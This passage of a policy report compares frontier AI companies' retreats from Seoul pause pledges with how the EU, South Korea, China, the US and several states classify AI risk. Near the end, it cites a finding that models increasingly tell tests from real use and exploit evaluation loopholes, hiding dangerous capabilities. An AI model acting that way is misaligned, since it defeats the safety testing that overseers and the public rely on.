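| 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Technology Innovation Institute | None | December 2025 |

The June 2026 entries come from the Future of Life Institute, which had seven outside experts grade nine companies on public evidence and a survey. The highest grade for a safety framework was Anthropic's B-. The institute campaigns for tougher action on AI, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that several of the graders have long worried about advanced AI, so the grades are the opinions of a fairly strict panel. The changes to the companies' pause pledges are easier to check because the old and new policies are public.

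Anthropic made the most explicit change. Under its old policy, it would stop training a model that reached a certain threshold unless it could be sure the model would be safe. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes one executive, who told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" while "competitors are blazing ahead". The company now publishes a risk report every three to six months and has promised outside reviews of those reports. It may justify going ahead partly by comparing its own risks with its competitors'. If that comparison plays a major role in a decision, the board and a separate oversight trust must approve. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

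OpenAI had already given itself a narrower exception in April 2025. It may adjust its safeguards in response to other developers' releases, as long as it says so publicly, the overall risk of severe harm does not rise, and its protections remain stronger than the other developers'. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers judged that Google DeepMind had in effect voided the pause commitments in its earlier frameworks and that Meta had also backed away from its own. Meta's new framework is otherwise more detailed than its old one, particularly on loss of control.

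xAI shows that precise numbers are not enough. It is one of the few companies with quantitative thresholds, but its framework does not tie them to particular safeguards or name who decides on a release. It also leaves room to argue that a model's expected benefits outweigh the risk that a test has revealed.

A company that might carry on with a model above its own threshold because a rival is doing the same has given up its Seoul promise not to develop or deploy such a model. Anthropic can say in its defence that the signatories said their approaches "may evolve", and that it announced its change and gave its reasons. But that flexibility covers how a company meets the commitments, and the promise not to develop or deploy is one of the commitments. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reports, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that many outsiders who follow the company closely think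 it has broken its commitments. It is harder for outsiders to tell whether Anthropic has actually released a model that its old policy would have stopped.

Each company sets its own thresholds, so it can also avoid openly breaking its commitments by raising them. Companies therefore have little incentive to be candid, because one that quietly redefined "intolerable" would appear more faithful to the Seoul commitments than one that admitted it would not pause alone.

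Mistral and Z.ai each promised to publish a framework by February 2025 and had none sixteen months later. Mistral told Axios that the institute's approach penalises open models, because businesses that use its published weights can build in whatever safety controls they need. That may be a fair complaint about the grading, but it doesn't explain why Mistral failed to publish the framework it had promised.

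### What companies promised in New Delhi

In February 2026, global frontier AI companies and Indian developers such as Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani.ai and Soket endorsed two voluntary promises called the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments.

In the first commitment, the companies agreed to analyse and publish anonymised, aggregated data on how people use their systems, as Nolan reports. According to IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South*, the stated purpose is to give policymakers evidence about jobs, skills, productivity and economic change. An economist could use such data to see, for example, whether accountants mostly ask a chatbot for advice or hand it entire tasks.

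The second commitment is to strengthen "multilingual and contextual evaluations", meaning tests of how well models work in different languages and local settings. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first of its kind and the result of years of research and advocacy. Here too, the companies can choose their own tools and methods, according to Construction World's *India Unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments*.

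The two New Delhi promises are much easier to keep than Seoul's. A company can keep both by publishing some statistics and running more tests, and it never has to delay or withhold a model. Neither promise involves thresholds, severe risks or a safety framework, so a company could keep both and still release a model that it had promised in Seoul to hold back.

The commitments could still help modestly with safety. A model might refuse a dangerous request in English but answer it in Hindi or Swahili, and a developer that tests only in English would miss the problem. The companies promised to evaluate models across languages, but they did not commit to any action if the results were bad.

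### Were the Seoul promises worth having?

One objection, which the evidence strongly supports, is that the companies set their own tests and judged the results. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that almost no company gets a truly independent review of its safety evaluations. At OpenAI, leadership can reject the advice of the company's own safety group, and at Anthropic the chief executive has the final say on whether a risk assessment is adequate. These people are responsible for revenue as well as safety, and keeping the Seoul promise would cost their companies the most money just when it mattered.

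Even so, the promises probably changed what companies published. METR's first comparison of safety frameworks, in August 2024, covered three, and the December 2025 version covered twelve. Some companies might have written frameworks anyway because laws were on the way, but a public deadline probably contributed.

The promises also gave critics a standard for judging the companies. DeepSeek and Mistral both lack a framework, but only Mistral has broken a promise, because DeepSeek never signed at Seoul. Critics could identify Anthropic's retreat within days because the company had put its earlier promises in writing. But their scrutiny did not stop Anthropic from changing its policy, and it has not led Mistral to produce a framework.

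The best argument for the promises is that they influenced legislation. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the companies' frameworks informed binding rules in the EU, California and New York, and they take Anthropic's retreat as a reason to put such requirements into law. California now requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it, so breaking one can carry a penalty. This fixes only part of the problem, because the company still writes the framework and chooses its thresholds, and it can try to rewrite a threshold it finds inconvenient.

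## How do the main jurisdictions classify AI risk?

The EU and South Korea classify AI both by its uses and by the underlying models. China mostly regulates particular kinds of public-facing service, while the US federal government uses a classified benchmark to single out models that are good at hacking. California, New York and Illinois put duties on the largest frontier developers. Japan, the United Kingdom, India and Singapore have no general legal classification of AI risk and rely mainly on guidance and existing regulators.

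### European Union

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, classifies AI systems by use and separately identifies general-purpose models that could cause large-scale harm. If a company builds a recruitment tool on another developer's frontier model, the company is responsible for the tool and the developer is responsible for the model.

The Act sorts uses into four levels:

- Prohibited uses include manipulating people in harmful ways and scoring them unfairly on their behaviour. Nobody may sell or use an AI system for these purposes.
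- High-risk uses include hiring, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. AI that acts as a safety component in a regulated product, such as a medical device or a toy, can also be high-risk. The provider must manage the system's risks, document how it works, make human oversight possible, and check it against the Act's requirements before selling it.
- Transparency duties apply to AI that could deceive people. Companies must tell users when they are talking to a chatbot, label deepfakes, and mark AI-generated content so that software can detect it.
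- Minimal-risk uses are everything else, such as spam filters, and carry almost no duties under the Act.

The provider is the first to decide whether its system is high-risk. Even in a listed field, it may conclude that the system does only a narrow procedural task and doesn't really influence decisions, so the high-risk duties don't apply. It has to write down its reasoning, and the national authorities can overrule it. Software that puts job applications into a common format might be exempt on these grounds, but software that profiles and ranks the applicants could not be.

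The EU AI Act classifies general-purpose models by whether they have "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. There is no settled way to measure this, so the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has them. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. It may then argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel of independent experts.

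The EU AI Act requires all developers of general-purpose models to document them, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Developers whose models pose a "systemic risk" must also address the danger of large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives as examples chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

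Most of the relevant developers show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice. According to Zhang and colleagues, a developer following the code writes a safety framework that sorts its models into risk tiers based on measurable capabilities. At least one tier must describe capabilities that no current model has, and the developer must estimate when it might build a model that goes beyond its highest tier. It must also report serious incidents quickly, within two days if critical infrastructure suffers serious and irreversible disruption. A developer that doesn't sign the code must prove its compliance another way. The safety framework, which companies promised voluntarily at Seoul, is now the usual way to meet a legal duty in Europe.

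These duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for a year. Its AI Office spent that year collecting information from developers and discussing how they could improve their risk assessments, according to the European Commission (2026). On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, order a developer to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

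Most of the high-risk duties are not yet in force. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. National Law Review reports that the Omnibus moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as recruitment tools, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The European Commission gives a new date of 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI inside regulated products. The Act therefore already classifies a recruitment tool as high-risk, but the tool's provider has none of the high-risk duties yet. Laws on discrimination and data protection still apply to the tool.

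*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the European Union's Omnibus, explains in its recitals that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up the bodies that would check compliance. Companies would have had to meet requirements without an agreed way to show that they had met them.

The law firm DLA Piper (2026) stresses that the Omnibus kept all of the Act's risk categories. But the Omnibus did move some of their boundaries, for example by narrowing the definition of a "safety component". An AI system now has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. Software that only improves a machine's performance or convenience doesn't qualify on that ground, even if the machine is a regulated product. This should keep trivial features out of the high-risk category, but it also makes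 the provider's description of its product more important.

The Omnibus also expanded the prohibited category. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider breaks the ban if it sells a system intended for this, or if its system foreseeably and reproducibly generates such material and the provider has not taken reasonable, adequate steps to prevent that. An ordinary image generator can therefore fall into the prohibited category because its provider neglected the safeguards.

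Lawmakers also weakened a duty that already applied to companies at every risk level. Providers and users of AI previously had to ensure that their staff understood the technology. They now have to take measures to support that understanding, which is easier to do and to prove.

### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Like the EU's Act, it covers both uses and models, but it does not list prohibited uses, and its fines are much smaller.

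The Korean Act defines "high-impact AI" as AI that could significantly affect people's lives, safety or basic rights, and that companies or public bodies use in certain listed fields. These include energy, drinking water, healthcare, nuclear facilities, hiring, lending, transport and the assessment of schoolchildren. A company first reviews whether its own system is high-impact, and may ask the Ministry of Science and ICT to confirm. If the system is high-impact, the company must have a risk management plan, explain the system's results as far as technically possible, protect users, provide human oversight and keep records. Companies must also tell users in advance when a product relies on high-impact or generative AI.

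For models, the government set a training-compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP by decree, ten times the EU's figure. A model that crosses the threshold is covered only if it also uses the most advanced technology and poses a broad and serious risk to life, safety or basic rights. The developer of a covered model must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, and be ready to monitor and respond to safety incidents.

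The EU's threshold creates a presumption that the developer has to rebut, whereas South Korea's is one of several conditions a model has to meet. The Korean category is therefore narrower than its threshold alone would make it.

The Act's administrative fines go up to 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any. South Korea is ahead of the EU in applying duties to AI in hiring and healthcare, but a large company that ignored those duties would risk very little money. It would probably worry more about a corrective order from the ministry or the resulting bad publicity.

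### China

Chinese regulators have written separate rules for particular AI technologies and services, including recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI. China has no single AI law like the EU's or South Korea's.

The most important of these for frontier models are the Interim Measures for generative AI services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China and other agencies issued in 2023. They cover services offered to the public in mainland China, so they don't apply to a company that develops a model only for internal use. A public service that could shape opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and register with the regulator before launch. This category is very broad because almost any popular chatbot could shape opinion.

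According to Zhang and colleagues, a provider has to show in the assessment that its model upholds "core socialist values", avoids discrimination, competes fairly, respects individual rights, and is reasonably transparent and reliable. A recommended national standard from April 2025 turns these goals into tests covering 31 kinds of risk. The state thus has a say before a product reaches the public, whereas the EU's rules for general-purpose models do not give the Commission that power. But the Chinese assessors look mostly at the content a model produces. The researchers conclude that the rules mainly address content and security, with much less on preventing catastrophes.

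Other rules depend on the type of service. Since September 2025, providers have had to label AI-generated text, images, audio and video. In December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration published draft rules for human-like services, such as companion chatbots that imitate a personality and form an emotional bond with the user. The danger is that users become dependent on the product, which a test of its political content would not detect. AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, fall under the generative AI rules when companies offer them to the public, but those rules were written for text and images and are poorly suited to agents that make payments or change files.

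China sets out its official risk grading in the AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee and the country's computer emergency response team published in 2024 and updated in September 2025. The Framework groups risks into those inherent in the technology, those that come from its applications, and wider effects on society. It proposes grading a system by where people use it, how many people it reaches and how intelligent it is. The grading combines use-based and model-based classification, since the first two factors concern deployment and the third concerns capability.

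The Framework discusses weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, but it is non-binding guidance, and its grades impose no duties by themselves. China does have binding rules for harmful content. Its most detailed thresholds for catastrophic risks come from outside the government, in a framework that the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published in July 2025. This framework sets "yellow lines", where a developer should add protections, and "red lines", where it may have to stop developing or releasing a model. Zhang and colleagues recommend that regulators make such policies compulsory for frontier developers.

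None of the Chinese instruments described here relies on a training-compute threshold. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), from the World Internet Conference, a Chinese-led international organisation, does not use one either. The paper defines frontier AI by its capabilities and includes agents and robots built on frontier models. This definition can still cover powerful models when developers learn to train them with less compute, but a developer cannot tell from its planned training compute whether its next model will count.

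### The US federal government

The US has no general federal law that classifies AI by risk. Employers and lenders that use AI must follow existing laws on discrimination and consumer protection. The National Institute of Standards and Technology also publishes a voluntary risk-management framework for companies.

President Trump introduced a federal category for frontier models on 2 June 2026, when he signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order gave officials 60 days to create a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyber operations. It also required them to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify after consulting the White House and other agencies.

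The benchmark concerns only cyber capabilities. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would not meet the order's description. European law would treat both biological and cyber dangers as possible systemic risks.

On paper, no duty follows from the label. The order told officials to design a voluntary framework that lets a developer do three things:

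1. Ask the government whether a model still in development is likely to be covered.
2. Give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
3. Work with the government to choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

A model's classification therefore affects who can use it first. Elsewhere in the order, Trump told officials to help organisations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. The aim is for defenders to find and fix weaknesses in their software before attackers can use a similar model to exploit them.

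The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) notes that the decision belongs to an official in the defence department rather than to a civilian body such as the Commerce Department. The firm expects the process to work like a classified intelligence function, without the public rulemaking that usually lets companies and citizens comment on a regulation. Some secrecy is sensible, because a published benchmark for offensive hacking could show attackers which techniques the government fears and help developers train a model to score just below the threshold.

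Secrecy about the framework is harder to justify, because the order classified the benchmarking process but not the framework. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that officials finished it by the deadline, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft. A White House official said the framework did not have to be broadcast to everyone just because it was unclassified. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that companies at a White House meeting then agreed to the arrangement, but much of the industry still did not know which models it covered or who the trusted partners were.

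CBS News reported in September that the White House framework for testing AI models was still unpublished (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026), and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reported the same on 13 October. Conner adds that nobody outside the process knows whether the framework stops developers from sharing covered models with foreign governments. This uncertainty is a practical problem for an ally deciding whether to run its own tests on an American model.

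Whether the system is really voluntary is also disputed. The order states that it does not create any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". But ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department applied export controls to two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Anthropic took both offline to comply with a directive that barred foreign nationals from using them. On 26 June the government let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies. The same day, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 Sol model to customers the administration had approved, saying that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default".

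*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that these steps together amount to licensing. OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic, so it had good reason to agree when the government asked it to delay a full release. The administration approved a broad launch of GPT-5.6 in July. The think tank accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to give the president a temporary power to restrict dangerous models, subject to disclosure and judicial review.

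The think tank is right about the incentives, but its claim that the export controls contradict the order is weaker. Trump wrote only that the order's section on frontier models did not authorise licensing. He left agencies' existing legal powers untouched, and the Commerce Department used one of them. That makes the government's position easier to defend legally, but a developer that knows the Department could do the same again is not much freer to choose. The evidence so far comes from two companies in June and July, before officials had completed the framework, so it shows more about how the administration used its leverage than about how the finished system works.

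### California, New York and Illinois

Three states have put public, legally binding duties on frontier developers. Their laws classify developers as well as models, and place the most extensive duties on companies that are both technically advanced and rich.

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, counting the compute used for later fine-tuning. A company that trains one is a frontier developer, and it becomes a "large" frontier developer if it and its affiliates had combined revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. The company can work out both figures itself, without waiting for an official decision.

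A large frontier developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The statute defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with certain weapons, committing serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. The framework Anthropic wrote to comply with the new laws uses the figures of fifty deaths and $1 billion because of this definition.

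Smaller frontier developers don't have to publish a framework, but they must publish basic information about a new model and report critical safety incidents. The usual reporting deadline is 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers can face civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *New York RAISE Act*, a November 2026 article in The Paypers, the law will apply to large frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and registration has already opened. They will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Zhang and colleagues add that the frameworks must describe in detail how a developer tests for capabilities that could lead to catastrophic misuse or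 loss of control.

Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027 and goes further in checking compliance. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An auditor could check whether a company had followed its own framework, but the company would still choose the thresholds.

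In December 2025, Trump issued an executive order aimed at overriding state AI laws. Zhang and colleagues point out that the federal government generally cannot do this without an act of Congress. So for now, a large developer in California may face both a published state threshold based on computation and a secret federal one based on hacking ability.

### Countries that rely on guidance and existing regulators

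Japan's AI Promotion Act, fully in force since September 2025, has no risk categories or training-compute threshold. It set up a government headquarters for AI under the prime minister. Companies are expected to cooperate with national policy, but the act does not provide for fines. The government can investigate cases where AI has violated people's rights, and then give the companies involved guidance or advice. Separate, non-binding guidelines for business contain detailed recommendations for developers and users. Companies that cause harm may still be liable under Japan's ordinary laws on privacy, copyright or product safety.

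In the United Kingdom, existing regulators assess AI in the fields where people use it. The medicines regulator covers diagnostic software, for example, and the Financial Conduct Authority covers a bank's lending model. In the 2022 policy paper that Ritchie and colleagues quote, ministers told regulators to focus on high-risk concerns rather than "hypothetical or low risks", and to prefer guidance to new burdens. Each regulator decided what was high-risk in its own field, so a British company faces several partial classifications.

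This arrangement lets people who understand medicine judge medical AI, but the government warned in 2021 that regulators might contradict each other or have overlapping powers. Four regulators, covering communications, competition, data protection and finance, had already formed a joint forum in 2020 to coordinate their work. The government elected in 2024 promised legislation for the most powerful models, which sector regulators cannot easily cover, but had not delivered it by July 2025. Ritchie and colleagues propose filling this gap with a flexible regulator for the most advanced AI development.

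India's main document is the AI Governance Guidelines, which its technology ministry published in November 2025. The guidelines are based on the view that existing laws can deal with many AI harms. For instance, using a deepfake to impersonate a bank customer is already an offence, and data protection law already restricts how companies use personal information. One of the guidelines' seven principles is "innovation over restraint".

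In its guidelines, the ministry recommends a risk assessment framework specific to India, based on empirical evidence of harm there. It sorts harms into malicious use, bias and discrimination, failures of transparency, systemic risks, loss of control and threats to national security, and asks for particular attention to vulnerable groups. The guidelines do not rank AI systems by level of risk or attach duties to each level. They make the risk framework one of the government's short-term tasks, and give new coordinating bodies and the country's AI Safety Institute a role in developing policy. In the meantime, they encourage voluntary safeguards.

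India has good reasons for its own AI risk assessment. A lending model could infer an applicant's caste from a surname, and a scheme written for Europe might not test for that. Hundreds of millions of Indians could also soon have their first experience of a public service through AI.

Assessing risk from evidence of past harm is sensible for ranking common problems such as fraud. It works badly for rare disasters, because there is little evidence until one has happened. India's guidelines mention loss of control, but an incident database cannot show how likely a frontier model is to cause the first incident of its kind. India would also need results from tests of dangerous capabilities.

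India has made binding rules for problems it considered urgent. Amendments to its rules for online platforms, in force since February 2026, require labels on synthetic media and much faster removal of unlawful content. These rules apply to any convincing fake, regardless of which model made it.

Singapore also prefers guidance. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) cites Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework and a later version for generative AI, which both advise companies and public bodies. Under the original framework, a company estimates how likely a decision is to cause harm and how severe the harm would be, then chooses how closely a person should supervise the AI. For example, an online shop might let software recommend shoes without human review, while a hospital would want a doctor to approve a diagnosis. In January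 2026 Singapore added a framework for AI agents. All three frameworks are voluntary, but companies must still follow the country's laws on personal data, finance and other subjects.

### Local harms and industrial policy

At Bletchley, governments accepted that countries might classify risk according to "national circumstances". That phrase can cover the harms people face and the institutions available to deal with them, but also the companies a government wants to help. One test is to imagine the same system harming the same people, but supplied by a different company. If the supplier's duties would change, the classification depends at least partly on which companies the government wants to help.

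India's plan to use local evidence and consider vulnerable groups reflects how harms differ between countries. Caste discrimination in lending, for example, is a much greater risk in India than in Finland, whether the lender is a start-up or a multinational. Britain's use of existing regulators reflects its institutions, since its medicines regulator already had the staff and legal powers to assess medical software.

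The EU's treatment of medium-sized companies is closer to industrial policy than to risk classification. In the Omnibus, lawmakers extended some of the relief for small businesses to "small mid-caps", companies that have outgrown the usual definition of a small or medium-sized one. They justified this by the companies' rapid growth, innovation and "vital role in the Union's economy". But a faulty recruitment tool does a rejected job applicant the same harm even if a fast-growing European firm made it. Lawmakers can reply that the same paperwork costs a small firm proportionately more, and that they kept the Act's overall level of protection. The argument about cost is reasonable, but it doesn't address how dangerous the tool is.

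Many decisions have both institutional and economic motives. The EU delayed its high-risk rules because the standards and the national bodies were late, but the delay also saved companies money. Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025) reports that Peter Norwood of the campaign group Finance Watch called the Commission's proposed delay "deregulate to accelerate" and warned that it would harm consumers. Norwood's examples were a loan refused because of a biased model and an insurance premium raised because of predicted health, without the customer's knowledge.

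A classification based on local harms isn't necessarily good, either. China's special category for services that can mobilise the public reflects a danger its government takes seriously, and it applies to Chinese and foreign companies alike. Many people elsewhere would call the resulting checks censorship. The distinction helps identify a government's motive, but other countries still have to decide whether they share its idea of harm.

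The table gives the position in December 2026, except where it states an earlier date.

| Jurisdiction | What it classifies, and by what test | Who decides | Main duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: uses | AI systems, by use: prohibited, high-risk, transparency or minimal | Provider first; authorities can overrule | Ban, safety requirements, disclosure, or almost none | Bans and most transparency duties in force; high-risk duties from December 2027 and August 2028 |
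| EU: models | General-purpose models with high-impact capabilities, presumed above 10²⁵ FLOP | European Commission, after the developer notifies it | Evaluate and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents | Duties since August 2025; Commission enforcement since August 2026 |
| South Korea | High-impact uses; models above 10²⁶ FLOP that meet further conditions | Company first; ministry can confirm high-impact status | Risk management, human oversight, user notices | In force since January 2026; grace period for fines |
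| China | Public services, by type and by ability to influence opinion; separate official risk grading | Cyberspace Administration | Security assessment and registration before launch; labelling | Service rules binding; risk grading is guidance |
| US federal government | Models, by performance on a classified cyber benchmark | NSA director | None in the order; voluntary early access for the government | Framework complete in August 2026; unpublished in mid-October |
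| California | Developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Developer applies the test; state enforces | Publish and follow a safety framework; report incidents | In force since January 2026 |
| New York | Large frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Developer registers; state enforces | Publish and follow a safety framework; report incidents within 72 hours | From January 2027 |
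| Illinois | Large frontier developers | State enforces, with independent auditors | Annual independent audit | Law from January 2027; audits from 2028 |
| Japan | No general risk categories | Government investigates individual cases | Cooperate with national policy; no fines under the AI law | In force since September 2025 |
| United Kingdom | AI in use, sector by sector | Existing regulators | Existing sector law | No frontier law as of July 2025 |
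| India | Types of harm, with a plan for an India-specific risk framework | Ministry and new coordinating bodies | Existing law, voluntary safeguards, labels on synthetic media | Guidelines since November 2025; labelling rules since February 2026 |
| Singapore | Decisions, by likelihood and severity of harm | Each company | None under the frameworks; existing law applies | Guidance, extended to agents in January 2026 |

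## What happens when countries classify the same model differently?

When countries classify a model differently, its developer may have to do detailed safety work for one government and none for another. The government with the stricter rule is likely to learn about the model first, and the summit declarations don't require it to warn the others.

### One model and three thresholds

A developer can estimate a model's training compute before it starts training. The European Commission (2025) gives this approximation, in its guidelines for developers, for some large language models that use all their parameters on every piece of text:

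C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the weights), and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train on one token. Running the token through the model takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

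Suppose a rich American company, which already sells a much larger model, trains a new one with 4 × 10¹¹ parameters on 2 × 10¹³ tokens:

C ≈ 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 4.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is 4.8 times the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ but only 48% of the 10²⁶ threshold in both the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and the South Korean decree, as summarised in Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). The Commission accepts estimates within 30% of the true figure, but an error of that size would not move this model across any of the thresholds.

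Now suppose that a software firm uses the model to build a tool that ranks emergency patients by how urgently they need care.

| Jurisdiction | The model, at 4.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | The hospital triage tool |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Presumed to pose systemic risk. The developer must notify the Commission, test the model, reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. | High-risk, but those duties start in December 2027, or August 2028 if the tool is covered as a regulated medical device. |
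| South Korea | Below the threshold, so no frontier safety duties. | High-impact. The firm needs a risk management plan, human oversight, user protection and records now. |
| California | Below the threshold, so SB 53 requires no safety report on it. | SB 53 has no rules for particular uses. Ordinary health and consumer law applies. |

In December 2026, the EU therefore has frontier duties in force for the model but has postponed the high-risk duties for the tool, while South Korea regulates the tool but not the model. South Korea's grace period for fines is still running, but the ministry rejected calls to suspend the duties themselves (Yoo, 2025, *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*).

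The developer could try to have the model removed from the EU's category, because the frontier advances every year. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) estimates that GPT-4 used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the example model has only 2.4 times the training compute of a system from 2023. The developer might well persuade the Commission that the model is no longer at the frontier. Good safeguards would not help its case, because the Commission does not accept them as a reason to declassify a model. The developer's duties also continue while officials consider the case.

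The table simplifies California's position. Lawmakers narrowed the bill to exclude models below the threshold, according to a California Assembly analysis, but they wrote in the final law that such models might one day pose catastrophic risks too. The company in this example is still a "frontier developer" because of its larger model, so the law encourages but does not require it to report critical safety incidents involving the smaller one. The law's whistleblower rules protect safety staff at a frontier developer who warn of a catastrophic danger from any of its general-purpose models, including the smaller one.

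With a modest change in training, to 4.2 × 10¹³ tokens, the total would be about 1.01 × 10²⁶ FLOP, just over California's threshold. At that level, whether the model crosses the threshold could depend on how computation is counted. The Commission tells developers to include the computation used to generate private synthetic training data, even data they later discarded. California's definition covers the original training run and later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, but does not mention synthetic data. Two governments could therefore adopt the same threshold and still disagree about which models cross it.

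### Which country would find out first?

The European Commission would probably be the first of these authorities to learn that the model exists, because of its two-week notification rule. Companies plan their computing budgets in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate a model's training compute before the main training run. It could therefore hear about the model before the company trains it.

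But the compute estimate in the notification cannot show whether the model would help someone make a pathogen. The developer would normally discover that in its own tests. The Commission could then use its enforcement powers to get the results, and it can fine a company just for refusing an information request (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Commission may struggle to keep up, since its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

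The answer could be different for a hacking capability. If the developer volunteered the model for the US government's classified cyber benchmark, American officials might know how dangerous it was before the Commission asked. South Korea and California would have no right under their frontier rules to be told about either kind of danger. South Korean officials might first notice a problem when the triage tool failed.

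California could learn more about a model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP than it would in this case. Every three months by default, large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using such models inside the company. State officials could therefore hear about a dangerous model that the company had not released anywhere.

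Foreign governments are not guaranteed to learn about safety incidents reported in California. SB 53 lets the state pass reports of critical safety incidents to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but does not list foreign governments as recipients. The reports are also exempt from public records requests. Joint testing by government institutes can overcome some of these barriers, but only for models that developers let them test.

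### Repeated tests and staggered releases

A company that sells one model worldwide may have to prepare evaluations for the Commission, give American officials early access and complete a security assessment for China. This work is only partly duplicated, because the governments are looking for different things. A Chinese assessor checking a model's political content, for example, learns little about its biological weapons risk. The paperwork overlaps more, and California has reduced that burden by letting developers include the required information in a longer document, such as the technical report they already publish with a new model.

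The cost of a second round of tests falls on very few companies. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that SB 53 covers about five to eight companies, all of which can afford it.

Testing a model again can also be useful. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. A second team may catch what the first missed if it uses different methods, but this is much less likely if it only reruns the developer's test.

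Companies release products later in some places because of regulation. In 2023, Google launched its Bard chatbot in about 180 countries but kept it out of the EU for two months while the Irish data protection regulator asked questions. In 2024, Meta withheld its multimodal Llama models, which could interpret both images and text, from the EU and blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment. Both disputes were mainly about personal data. It is much harder to find a company that skipped a country because of how that country classified frontier risk, though companies rarely explain such decisions in full.

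The most abrupt restrictions on frontier models came from a developer's home government. When the US applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, customers abroad lost access regardless of how their own governments would have classified the models. OpenAI's staged release of GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar effect for a few weeks. A country with lenient rules can therefore still have to wait for a model because another government is worried about it.

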